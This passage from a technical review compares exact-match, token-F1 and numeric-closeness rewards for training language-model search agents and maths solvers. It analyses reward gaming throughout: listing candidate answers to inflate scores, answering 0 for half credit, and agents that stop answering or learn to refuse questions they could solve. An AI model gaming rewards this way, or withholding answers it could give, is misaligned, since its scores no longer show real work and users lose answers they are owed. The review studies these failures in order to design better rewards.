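A β below 1 gives more weight to precision, so it penalises extra words more heavily. If a model lists m candidates of equal length and one of them is the reference, precision is 1/m, recall is 1, and the score is (1 + β²)/(m + β²). The table shows the effect of β on a list of two candidates and on two incomplete names for John Quincy Adams.

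| Score | Two candidates, one correct | "John Adams" | "Adams" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| F1 (β = 1) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F0.5 (β = 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Precision only (β = 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Giving recall less weight, as the lower rows of the table do, reduces the reward for listing but increases the reward for leaving words out. With β = 0.5, listing two candidates still beats guessing when the likelier one has a probability below 0.56. The gain from listing disappears only when recall no longer counts. At that point, "Adams" earns full marks although it doesn't identify which president is the answer, and "John Adams" earns full marks although he is the wrong president.

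### Telling a judge to reject lists

A model judge can recognise a list without relying on punctuation. The prompt that Wu and colleagues used for their reward includes example answers to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. It marks "Malia and Sasha" as correct and an answer that mixes their names with "Susan" and "Einstein" as incorrect. It also marks an answer that names only Malia as incorrect, so the judge gives no partial credit for half of a two-part answer.

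The prompt distinguishes expressing doubt from listing several answers. An answer that names both daughters but adds that the speaker isn't sure still counts as correct, because it commits to one pair of names. If the judge applies these rules consistently, listing no longer increases the reward. An unsure model does best by giving its most likely answer, as it would under exact match, but without losing credit for unusual wording.

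A rule against lists can also reject good answers. On the earlier question about Rodney Crowell's record label, an agent that correctly reported both Warner and Sony could earn 0 if the judge treated Sony as contradicting the stored answer. The judge can avoid this error only if it has information that both answers are valid, so a rule against lists works best with references that have already been checked for missing answers.

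## Whether token F1 yields more correct answers than exact match

Both rewards score some answers wrongly, so only experiments can show which one trains the better agent. Three teams have trained search agents with each reward, keeping nearly everything else the same. Token F1 produced the better agent in two of the trials, and exact match did in the third.

| Trial | Model | Algorithm | Rollouts per question | Test score, trained with exact match | Test score, trained with token F1 |
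|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Reinforce++ | 16 | 36.3% | 53.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | PPO | 1 | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | PPO | 1 | 29.7% | 28.8% |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | GRPO | 5 | 27.1% | 30.5% |

The test score is exact match, averaged over three sets of questions in the top row and seven in the others. The trials used different training questions and prompts, so scores in different rows aren't comparable. Only Jayadas and colleagues report repeating their runs.

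### Why training rewards can't be compared

Comparing these agents by their average reward during training would be misleading, because each rule scores the same answers differently. Suppose an agent matches the reference on 40% of questions. Under exact match, its average reward is 0.4 if a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, but −0.2 if a miss scores −1, as in Song's trial. Under token F1, the average is at least 0.4 and usually higher, because some of the other answers get partial credit.

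Jayadas and colleagues also tested F1 with the 0.1 format floor from *ReSearch*. In their training logs, all three agents matched the reference on 4.5% to 4.8% of training questions at the first measurement, but their average rewards already differed by a factor of 2.5. The last two columns show the highest values each agent reached in the longest set of runs.

| Training reward | Average reward at first | Highest average reward | Highest share of exact matches in training |
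|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.045 | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| Token F1 | 0.072 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Token F1 with floor | 0.113 | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The agent with the highest reward had the lowest share of exact matches. A fair comparison therefore requires scoring every agent with the same measure on the same test questions. In two trials, the choice of test measure did not change which reward did better. Agents trained with exact match did better in Xu's trial even when scored by F1, and agents trained with F1 did better in the trial by Jayadas and colleagues even when scored by exact match.

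### A large gain without partial credit

Song and colleagues report the largest difference. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use the search tool by rewarding searches and correct formatting on 350 questions. They then trained it on 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, rewarding its answers by exact match, cover match or token F1. The table shows exact-match scores on three test sets and average cover match, the paper's own summary figure.

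| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average cover match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 39.7% |
| Cover match | 53.4% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 59.5% |
| Token F1 | 58.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 60.6% |

The paper describes the gain from F1 over exact match as 52.6%, which is the relative increase from 39.7% to 60.6%. But cover match, a binary reward, produced nearly the same gain. The trial is therefore good evidence that this exact-match run did poorly, but only weak evidence that rewarding near misses helps. The agent trained with F1 did score 2.5 points higher on average exact match than the one trained with cover match, and Song and colleagues report that training with cover match often led to long responses with irrelevant information around the correct answer.

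The scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA don't fit well with their suggestion that exact match did badly because it is too strict for open-ended questions. The agent trained with exact match got 29.0% by exact match, 29.0% by cover match and 30.0% by token F1. If its answers had often been right but worded differently, the two lenient scores would have been clearly higher. The 71% of its answers that failed exact match had an average F1 of only about 0.01, so most of them must have shared no words with the reference or been missing. The failed answers of the agent trained with F1 had an average F1 of 0.19.

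The agent also did worse on these questions than Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size, which got 32.6% by cover match without searching. This is strange because the agent had trained on questions from the same dataset. On HotpotQA, its other training source, it was only 3 points behind the F1 agent, and its failed answers overlapped with the references about as much. Something specific seems to have gone wrong in this run, and without a repeat we can't tell whether exact match would cause it again.

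The rewards also differed in scale. Exact match and cover match gave +1 or −1, F1 gave between 0 and 1, and a format error subtracted 2 in every case. The format penalty was therefore twice as large with F1, relative to the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The difference in scale can't explain why exact match did so much worse than cover match, because those two used the same scale.

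The F1 agent also wrote the longest responses during training and the exact-match agent the shortest, counting both the reasoning and the answer. Shorter responses could mean that the exact-match agent skipped steps on questions that needed several, but the paper doesn't test this.

### An agent that stopped answering

Xu and colleagues found the opposite with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models for 600 steps on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a prompt that told the model to search or answer directly without first writing out its reasoning. Besides exact match and token F1, they tested F1 with small penalties for failing to search or failing to answer. The scores are averages over seven test sets.

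| Model and test score | Trained with token F1 | Trained with exact match | Trained with F1 and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, exact match | 39.1% | 42.2% | 42.9% |
| 7 billion, token F1 | 47.1% | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| 3 billion, exact match | 28.8% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 billion, token F1 | 35.0% | 35.2% | 40.0% |

The advantage of exact match over plain F1 is small at 3 billion parameters and moderate at 7 billion. Over a third of the 3.1-point difference at 7 billion comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so about ten answers account for more than a point of the average. Plain F1 did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA (39.2% against 36.0%). The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the differences is due to chance.

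One of the two reasons Xu and colleagues give for F1's poor results is answer length. During the first 250 steps, before training became unstable, the average length was 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match, and 90% of answers were no longer than 4 with F1 and 3 with exact match. F1 penalizes extra words less than exact match does, so if they were the main problem, the gap between the two agents should have been much smaller when both were tested with F1 instead of exact match. At 7 billion parameters it only fell from 3.1 points to 2.5, so extra words explain little of the gap. At 3 billion it fell from 0.9 to 0.2, which fits the explanation better, although both differences are tiny.

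The more important reason is that the F1 agents sometimes stopped answering. When their scores fell sharply, the share of rollouts with a final answer fell too, while accuracy among the answers they did give stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and saw it at both model sizes. They explain that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one, so the model can skip the reasoning without lowering its reward.

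This explanation is incomplete, because a missing answer also earns 0 under exact match. If anything, F1 rewards answering more, since an answer's F1 score is never lower than its exact-match score. Suppose a model matches the reference on 30% of questions and earns an average F1 of 0.2 on the rest. Answering every question then earns an average of 0.30 under exact match and 0.44 under F1, while never answering earns 0 under both.

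*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training can overshoot and teach a model to refuse nearly everything, including questions it can answer. The rewards it studies give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Within ten training steps, models in the paper's experiments began to refuse questions they could still solve. The theory can't explain what happened to Xu's agents, however, because the proof requires that answering every question would lose points on average. That is impossible when wrong answers carry no penalty, as with exact match and token F1.

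Training with exact match usually makes search agents answer more often, even when they shouldn't. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions for which the researchers had deleted the evidence from the searchable documents. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of them. After at most 100 steps of Search-R1 training with an exact-match reward, it declined 3% to 14%, depending on the random seed. This is expected, because a guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining.

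Exact match doesn't always prevent answer avoidance either. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained agents with exact match and a prompt that required written reasoning before each action, and this training also collapsed. After the collapse, an agent was asked what year the first *Curious George* book came out. It retrieved a passage that gave 1941, then kept repeating "1941" in its reasoning without submitting it. (The reference answer was 1939, so submitting 1941 would have earned 0 anyway.) Changing the prompt but not the reward was enough to stop the collapse.

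Neither reward is higher for not answering than for answering, so the cause probably lies in the training process. Random drift or errors in PPO's predictions of future reward could start a decline in the answer rate. Once an agent has nearly stopped answering, almost every reward is 0 under either rule, so training does little to raise the answer rate again.

### What the penalties add

The penalties remove this trap by making a missing answer worse than a wrong one. The full reward is

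R = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer],

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. An agent that searches and answers wrongly earns at least 0, while one that searches and gives no answer earns −0.1. With this reward, training was stable and both models scored higher than with exact match.

However, Xu and colleagues didn't report an agent trained with exact match and the same penalties. The comparison in their table therefore changes both the metric and the penalties, and exact match might have gained as much from the penalties as F1 did. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) makes this plausible. It added a reward for correct formatting to exact match, again with PPO and a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger format rewards made training faster. A very small one had little effect on the final score,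 and a very large one seemed to make the model focus on format at the expense of its answers.

Xu and colleagues also trained agents with REINFORCE, which gives a second comparison between exact match and penalised F1.

| Model and algorithm | Exact match | F1 with penalties | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, PPO | 42.2% | 42.9% | +0.7 |
| 7 billion, REINFORCE | 42.5% | 44.2% | +1.7 |
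| 3 billion, PPO | 29.7% | 32.1% | +2.4 |
| 3 billion, REINFORCE | 32.8% | 33.1% | +0.3 |

(For the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with REINFORCE and exact match, the paper prints an average of 43.7%, but the agent's seven scores average 42.5%.) Penalised F1 beat exact match in all four comparisons, though the size of its lead follows no clear pattern. At 3 billion parameters, switching from PPO to REINFORCE raised the exact-match agent's score by 3.1 points, more than changing the reward did with either algorithm. Changing the prompt had earlier raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 40.3% to 42.2%. The effect of the reward is thus no larger than that of other routine choices.

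### An agent that didn't finish

Jayadas and colleagues ran the most careful of the three trials. They trained the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue and tested it on 51,713 questions from seven datasets. They trained it three times with each of the three rewards, using a different random seed each time. The seed controlled the order of the training questions and the random choices in the rollouts. The runs had different lengths, so the main comparison uses each run's best score in its first 180 steps.

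| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Token F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |

All nine runs scored far above the untrained model's 9.2%. The exact-match reward came last at every seed, and it also had the lowest average when answers were scored by token F1 or cover match. The two versions of the F1 reward were too close to rank.

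Exact match came last at all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, each of the three rewards would have a one-in-three chance of coming last at each seed, so the chance of exact match coming last at all three would be (1/3)³, or 0.037. Counting the opposite outcome as well, with exact match first every time, doubles this to 0.074. The chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 0.111. Jayadas and colleagues had singled out exact match as the reward to test before they saw any results, but they hadn't formally predicted that it would lose, and an earlier pilot had suggested that the version with the floor would do worst. The most fitting figure is therefore 0.074, which makes the result suggestive but is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

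The comparison is also uncertain because the paper reports each run's best score from up to 18 tests, taken every ten steps on the same questions. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, possibly by more for some rewards than for others. Plain F1 beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, but according to the paper, only the 6.9-point difference is clearly larger than this inflation.

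That large difference also shrank with more training. The runs at seed 44 continued for 310 steps, and the exact-match agent recovered from 24.9% to 31.8%. By then it was slightly ahead of the agent trained with F1 and the floor (30.9%) but still behind the plain F1 agent (35.2%). Exact match may simply be slower to start. The other two sets of runs ended after 180 and 230 steps, so they can't show whether a late recovery is typical.

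Most of the deficit seems to come from rollouts that never produced an answer. The agents had at most ten turns and 8,192 tokens per rollout. At the start of training, about two thirds of rollouts hit the token limit and nearly three quarters gave no usable answer, so learning to finish was a large part of the task. The next table covers the four test sets that require linking several facts. Its last column includes only finished rollouts with exactly two searches, the number at which all three agents did best.

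| Training reward | Unfinished rollouts | Exact matches among finished rollouts with two searches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.8% | 38.6% |
| Token F1 | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| Token F1 with floor | 5.0% | 34.1% |

When the exact-match agent finished after two searches, it was right slightly more often than the others. As a rough estimate, if all finished rollouts had been as accurate as those with two searches, the overall scores would have been 29.8% for exact match, 33.0% for F1 and 32.4% for F1 with the floor. Under the same assumption, the exact-match agent would have scored 33.7%, the highest of all, if it had finished as often as the plain F1 agent. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because the questions it failed to finish may have been harder than average.

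Partial credit can teach a model to finish because only finished rollouts can receive it. Suppose all five rollouts on a question fail. Three run out of tokens, one gives an answer that shares no words with the reference, and one gives an answer with an F1 of 0.4. Exact match gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. Token F1 gives the overlapping answer an advantage of +2 and the other four −0.5. With the floor of 0.1 for finished answers, the overlapping answer gets +1.94, the other finished answer gets 0 and the unfinished rollouts get −0.65, so training directly discourages running out of tokens.

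The training logs are consistent with this account. By the end of the runs, both F1 agents hit the token limit in about 1% of rollouts, compared with 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% for the exact-match agent at the three seeds. In the longest runs, the plain F1 agent's average number of searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, while the exact-match agent's fell from 6.5 to 6.2. Training with F1 therefore reduced searching as well as improving accuracy.

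Any reward that is usually higher for a finished rollout than for an unfinished one could have had the same effect, even if wrong answers with more shared words don't come from better reasoning. Jayadas and colleagues didn't train an agent with exact match and a format floor, which would have tested this directly.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Model size can't explain why the trials disagree. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, F1 did better than exact match in Song's trial but worse in Xu's. It also did better at 0.8 billion parameters and worse at 3 billion, so there is no size above or below which it always does better.

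The lack of a format reward isn't enough to explain F1's failure either. The plain F1 agent in Jayadas and colleagues had no format floor, and it did about as well as the agent with one. Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with token F1 for 320 steps and found that format rewards were unnecessary. Their agent reached the 61.4% accuracy reported earlier, so it had not permanently stopped answering. Xu's penalties show that extra rewards or penalties can help when an agent stops answering, but many agents trained with F1 never do.

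Group size could matter, but no trial varied it. Jayadas and colleagues used groups of five, where F1 can provide a signal even when no answer is correct. Xu and colleagues used PPO with one rollout per question, so there were no groups in which F1 could have this effect. The results of those two trials fit this explanation. Song's results fit it less well, because cover match did nearly as well as F1 without giving any partial credit, and 16 rollouts per question should have made groups without a correct answer less common.

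The evidence for this explanation is indirect, even in the 0.8-billion-parameter trial. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often all the rewards in a group were equal, but they found that exact match produced the smallest parameter updates at every seed, as one would expect if many groups gave no signal. They also note that larger groups might solve the problem without partial credit.

Each team used a different algorithm to compare rewards, so the effect of the algorithm can't be separated from the effects of the other differences. F1 did worse than exact match only with PPO, but no one has compared plain F1 with exact match under two algorithms in otherwise identical conditions. Work on GRPO suggests that the answer won't be as simple as one algorithm suiting one reward, since GRPO is unstable with both. Xu and colleagues report that it often collapsed with exact match. Wu, Xie and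 colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, used token F1, given only when the format was correct. Their 7-billion-parameter agent started producing garbled text after 58 of 205 training steps, and their 3-billion-parameter agent did so after 292 of 410.

Their explanation is that negative advantages outweigh positive ones for most of training, so the model keeps moving away from fluent text that happened to end in a wrong answer. Many of the penalised steps were probably sound. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, about 44% of the penalised search steps had retrieved only documents that also appeared in correct rollouts for the same question. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter agent. Late in training, about 60% of the rollouts that ended in a wrong answer had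 a first search as good as that of a correct rollout. Penalising these rollouts also made the correct ones less likely, because both began almost identically.

Wu, Xie and colleagues gave their agents partial credit for overlapping words, but GRPO still penalised many useful searches. This is to be expected, because a good search followed by a wrong name usually earns nothing under token F1.

The explanation that fits best is that the losing agent in each trial failed to answer more often. In Xu's trial, this was the agent trained with F1, and in the trial by Jayadas and colleagues, the one trained with exact match. The answers that these agents did give were fairly good. Song's exact-match agent may have had the same problem on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its failures shared almost no words with the reference answers, although the paper doesn't report how often it gave no answer.

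Jayadas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Xu's result, but they point out that no one knows what triggers answer avoidance. Without a known trigger, we can't use the explanation to predict which reward will do better in a new experiment. Training can also collapse in other ways. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents trained with a reward for the final answer stopped searching between steps 300 and 400. The share of questions it answered rose to 99.3%, but its exact-match score fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and then to 19.2% by step 500.

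A clearer test would train four versions of the same agent, rewarding exact match or token F1, each with and without a penalty for giving no answer. Training each version with several seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance. If exact match with the penalty did as well as F1, F1's advantage in small agents would come from teaching them to finish, and partial credit for shared words would be unnecessary. If F1 still did better when all the agents finished equally often, that would be the first good evidence from these experiments that partial credit improves the answers themselves.

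## Whether a numerically closer answer reflects better reasoning

A numeric distance reward ranks wrong numbers by how close they are to the correct one. But distance describes only the result of a calculation, while training aims to improve the calculation itself. People who use these rewards assume that a close answer usually comes from mostly sound work. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, object that a binary reward gives the same 0 to an incoherent solution as to one with the right set-up and a slip in the last step. Some guidance for mathematics tutors relies on a similar idea. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023) describes one type of student error as the correct operation with a small numerical mistake, so that the answer is "slightly off". It describes a guess as an answer that seems unrelated to the problem.

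### The condition

For a closeness reward to improve reasoning, better reasoning must bring wrong answers closer to the reference on average. If c is the closeness of an answer, the condition is

E[c | wrong answer, better reasoning] > E[c | wrong answer, worse reasoning].

Closer answers have to reflect better reasoning among rollouts on the same question, because GRPO only compares rollouts within a question. Evidence that models make bigger errors and reason worse on hard questions than on easy ones would not be enough.

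The theorem about binary rewards doesn't establish whether a numerically closer answer reflects better reasoning, because Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct if it is "logically accurate and complete" and incorrect otherwise. A solution with a single error and one that is nonsense throughout are therefore both incorrect, but a closeness reward is useful only if it distinguishes between them.

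### Worked cases

Plain arithmetic often satisfies the condition. To multiply 47 by 86, a model might add 3,760 and 282 to get 4,042. Suppose it gets one digit of the total wrong by 1, with each of the four digits equally likely to be affected. Its answer will be off by 7% on average, while a random four-digit number would be off by an average of 62%. A reward based on closeness would therefore usually score the slip above the guess.

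Other problems break the link. In the table, closeness is 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0.

| Problem | Mistake | Answer given | Correct answer | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 86 | misread 282 as 283 | 4,043 | 4,042 | 1.00 |
| 47 × 86 | forgot to carry a 1 | 3,042 | 4,042 | 0.75 |
| Handshakes among 20 people | counted each handshake twice | 380 | 190 | 0 |
| Primes below 40 | counted numbers not divisible by 2 or 3 | 13 | 12 | 0.92 |
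| Remainder of 17⁶ divided by 1,000 | wrote 17² as 288 instead of 289 | 48 | 569 | 0.08 |
| Remainder of 17⁶ divided by 1,000 | slipped by 1 in the last step | 570 | 569 | 1.00 |

The two slips in the multiplication are about equally serious, but one reduces the reward by a quarter and the other barely reduces it. The handshake solution correctly counts 20 people each shaking 19 hands and omits only the division by two. It earns 0, while a guess of 200 without any working would earn 0.95.

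The method for counting primes is wrong, since it includes 1, 25 and 35 and leaves out 2 and 3, but these errors nearly cancel. (For primes below 30 they cancel completely and the method gives the correct answer, 10, so a binary reward would be fooled too.)

When a problem asks for a remainder, a small slip can put the answer far from the correct one. If the model finds each power by multiplying the last remainder by 17, each later step also multiplies an early error of 1 by 17, and the result wraps around at 1,000. The answer 48 is 521 away from the correct one, while a number picked at random between 0 and 999 would be about 255 away on average.

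Copying mistakes can also produce huge errors from sound reasoning. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates logical errors from slips in arithmetic or copying, such as writing 1,337,042 as 13,337,042. If the remaining steps only scale that number, a correct method gives an answer about ten times too large.

The size of an error can also depend on how far apart a problem's candidate answers are. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) classified models' mistakes, and in 38 cases the model had derived several candidate answers and chosen the wrong one. For example, the equation x² − 101x + 100 = 0 has the solutions 1 and 100, so a model that solved it correctly but then picked the wrong solution would be off by 99.

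### One wrong answer, several possible mistakes

Even if the size of an error did reflect the mistake behind it, a scorer would have to infer that mistake from a single number. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, studied how many different mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer. They started with wrong answers to school mathematics problems and asked a language model, playing a confident seventh-grader, to write 12 solutions that led to each one. They then filtered the solutions in three steps:

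- a small model, shown the solution without its last line, had to arrive at the same wrong answer;
- a model judge had to rate the mistake as realistic for a seventh-grader;
- another judge grouped solutions with the same underlying mistake and kept one from each group.

After filtering, 1,848 questions had at least one solution left, and 52.6% of those questions still had two or more distinct mistakes among their solutions. This shows that different mistakes can plausibly produce the same answer, but not how often they do so in real work. The solutions came from a model that had been given the answer to reach, and models also did the filtering.

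One of their problems shows how distance can rank mistakes badly. Julia buys a package of plastic spoons and her husband gives her 5 more. She uses 3 to taste her stew and has 12 left for the table, so the package held 12 + 3 − 5 = 10 spoons. The table shows four wrong answers a model might give and the GRPO advantages they would receive as one group.

| Working | What went wrong | Closeness | Advantage |
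|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 3 = 9 | ignored the gift and subtracted the used spoons | 0.9 | +1.43 |
| 12 − 5 = 7 | ignored the used spoons | 0.7 | +0.39 |
| 12 + 3 = 15 | ignored the gift | 0.5 | −0.65 |
| 12 − 5 − 3 = 4 | subtracted the used spoons | 0.4 | −1.17 |

The first solution makes two mistakes and each of the others makes one, but the first gets by far the largest advantage because its mistakes partly cancel.

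The answer 4 can also come from different reasoning. When the researchers asked a model to explain it, in one attempt the model solved the problem correctly, got 10, and then subtracted 6 for no good reason. Their filter is meant to reject such solutions as unrealistic for a student. A reward based only on the answer would give this attempt the same score as the sign error in the table.

Wrong answers often repeat rather than scatter around the correct one like measurement errors, which makes closeness less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with written reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on, which suggests that models make systematic mistakes. If several rollouts share a misconception, the distance between their answer and the reference depends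 on the particular problem. A closeness reward would then reinforce whichever common misconception happened to produce the nearest answer.

### Close answers without sound work

A model can also get close to the correct answer without writing any reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a 4-billion-parameter model answer competition problems immediately and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. For a problem whose answer is 809, these answers included 807, 808 and 810. A reward of 1 minus the relative error would give 808 a score of 0.999.

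The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers before this training. The correct answer was among the 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. A near miss might then be an imperfectly remembered answer, or just another number that starts with the same digit. The paper's other two examples are less striking because their closest listed wrong answers are 11% off.

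Mang and colleagues also classified flaws in solutions that reached the correct answer. Of the 131 flaws they counted, 22 were numerical coincidences, in which an invalid method happened to give the right number. In their example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. Cancelling the nines in 59/98 the same way gives 5/8, which is 3.8% too high. A binary reward would score 5/8 as 0, but a closeness reward would score it as 0.96.

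### What nobody seems to have measured

These cases show that the condition can fail, but not how often it does. No study appears to have measured how numerical error correlates with the quality of reasoning among wrong answers to the same question.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) provides the nearest figure for how common near-correct reasoning is. It examined outputs with a wrong choice, wrong reasoning or both. For two combinations of model and question type, about 1% of these outputs had nearly correct reasoning and a slightly wrong result, but the model still chose the right option. This is a poor estimate because it excludes every case in which the slightly wrong result led to a wrong choice.

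The evidence about correct answers is better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models, which are much larger than the models in most of these experiments. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 130 (84%) contained no false step, while all 83 with a wrong answer contained at least one. A correct answer was therefore strong evidence of sound reasoning. The solutions were labelled with where the first error occurred, not how much of the reasoning was sound, so we can't tell from the labels whether the closest of the 83 wrong answers came from the best reasoning.

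A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could sample many wrong rollouts per question, ask experts to grade the reasoning without seeing the final or reference answers, and check whether the better-reasoned solutions had final answers closer to the reference. They would need to report results by problem type, since multiplication and remainders would probably give very different correlations.

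### The partial credit in CADENCE

*CADENCE* provides the clearest evidence in favour of rewarding close numbers. It trains a student model with 0.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems under the guidance of a larger teacher. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher's probabilities for each token supply most of the training signal. Jha and Kumar add a reward based on the final answer. The closeness of an answer a to the reference a\* is

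p = 1 / (1 + |a − a\*| / max(|a\*|, 1)),

or 1/(1 + relative error) when the reference is at least 1 in size. A wrong rollout earns 0.10 × p. A correct one earns 0.30, plus 0.15 times the share of the group's four rollouts that gave the most common answer, so it always earns at least 0.34.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the full method raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 48.7% to 69.8%. When Jha and Kumar removed only the credit for close answers, accuracy reached 66.3%. This 3.5-point loss was the largest from removing any single component. Each figure is an average over five random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points or less, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

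The cause is harder to identify. *CADENCE* has nine removable components, and the losses from removing them one at a time add up to 18.5 points, but the loss from removing all nine together is only 6.7. The components therefore overlap or depend on each other, and the 3.5 points apply only when the other eight are present. Jha and Kumar also tested a simpler version with a binary reward, which reached 65.4%, but they didn't add partial credit to that version.

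The reward may also have helped by teaching the student to finish its solution within the limit of 192 tokens. A rollout with no readable number has a p of 0, while any number gets some credit. Token F1 seems to have taught small search agents to finish in much the same way. A version that gave every wrong number the same small reward would separate this effect from the effect of rewarding closeness.

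*CADENCE* uses a training formula that is unusually lenient towards wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so some wrong rollouts become less likely. *CADENCE* instead multiplies each rollout's reward by its average log-probability per token and maximises the result. This part of the training directly reinforces every wrong rollout that has a readable number, even when all four rollouts are wrong, and penalises no wrong rollouts. The weight of 0.10 has an effect here, unlike in GRPO, because the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A wrong rollout always gets less than a third of the reinforcement of a correct one.

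### Answering 0 every time

The closeness formula in *CADENCE* gives at least half marks to a model that always answers 0. If the reference has an absolute value of 1 or more, an answer of 0 has a relative error of exactly 1, so p = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the absolute value is smaller than 1, p is higher. The table shows scores for the handshake problem, where the correct answer is 190.

| Answer | Relative error | p | Reward |
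|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 380 (forgot to halve) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1,900 | 900% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| no number | none | 0 | 0 |

The nearly complete solution earns the same reward as an answer of 0. Any answer more than twice the correct one earns even less, because the relative error of an overestimate has no limit, while that of an underestimate can't exceed 1 unless the answer is negative.

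A student trained with *CADENCE* has little incentive to exploit this by answering 0. A wrong answer of 0 earns 0.05 and a correct answer earns at least 0.34, so trying to solve the problem has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. The student started with an accuracy of almost 50%, and its improvement suggests that it didn't learn to answer 0. GRPO would be more vulnerable. If it used p as the reward and four rollouts on the handshake problem answered 0, 570, 760 and 950, the 0 would get an advantage of +1.57, the 570 would get only +0.11, and the other two would get negative advantages.

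The formula is also hard to reconcile with a percentage reported in the paper. Jha and Kumar report that about 12% of wrong rollouts had a p above 0.1, which raised the share of rollouts with a meaningful reward from 49% to about 55%, though the abstract gives the starting share as 38%. But p exceeds 0.1 whenever the relative error is below 9, so for a reference of 190, every answer from 0 to 1,899 qualifies. If the 12% is right, the other 88% of wrong rollouts either missed by at least nine times the correct answer or gave no readable number, which would be surprising for grade-school problems. Perhaps many rollouts ran out of tokens, or the code used a stricter formula than the one in the paper.

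### What an unsure model should report

Distance rewards can also change which answer an unsure model should give. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the answer being 10, 30% to 20 and 30% to 30.

| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9 | 150 |
| 19 | 0% | 7.2 | 69 |
| 20 | 30% | 7 | 70 |
| 30 | 30% | 11 | 190 |

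Under exact match, the best answer is the most likely value, 10. If the reward falls in proportion to the absolute error, the best answer is the median, 20, since the correct value has a 0.7 probability of being 20 or less and a 0.6 probability of being 20 or more. If the reward falls with the squared error, the best answer is the mean, 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 19. The reward would then train the model to answer 19, even though the model assigns that value zero probability.

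Rewarding low relative error shifts the best answer downwards, because the same gap counts for more when the correct value is small. Suppose the correct answer has a 30% chance of being 10, a 30% chance of being 20 and a 40% chance of being 30. Exact match favours 30, the most likely value. A reward of 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0, favours 10, which has an expected reward of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for 20 and 0.55 for 30.

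The shape of the reward also affects whether a guess between two candidates can score best. The *CADENCE* formula has a sharp peak at the correct value and flattens further away, so a value between two candidates never beats both. With the original probabilities, its best answer is 10, the same as under exact match. A large bonus for an exactly correct answer has a similar effect. But the bonus can't rank answers in a GRPO group where every answer is wrong, so a guess in the middle can still get a positive advantage there.

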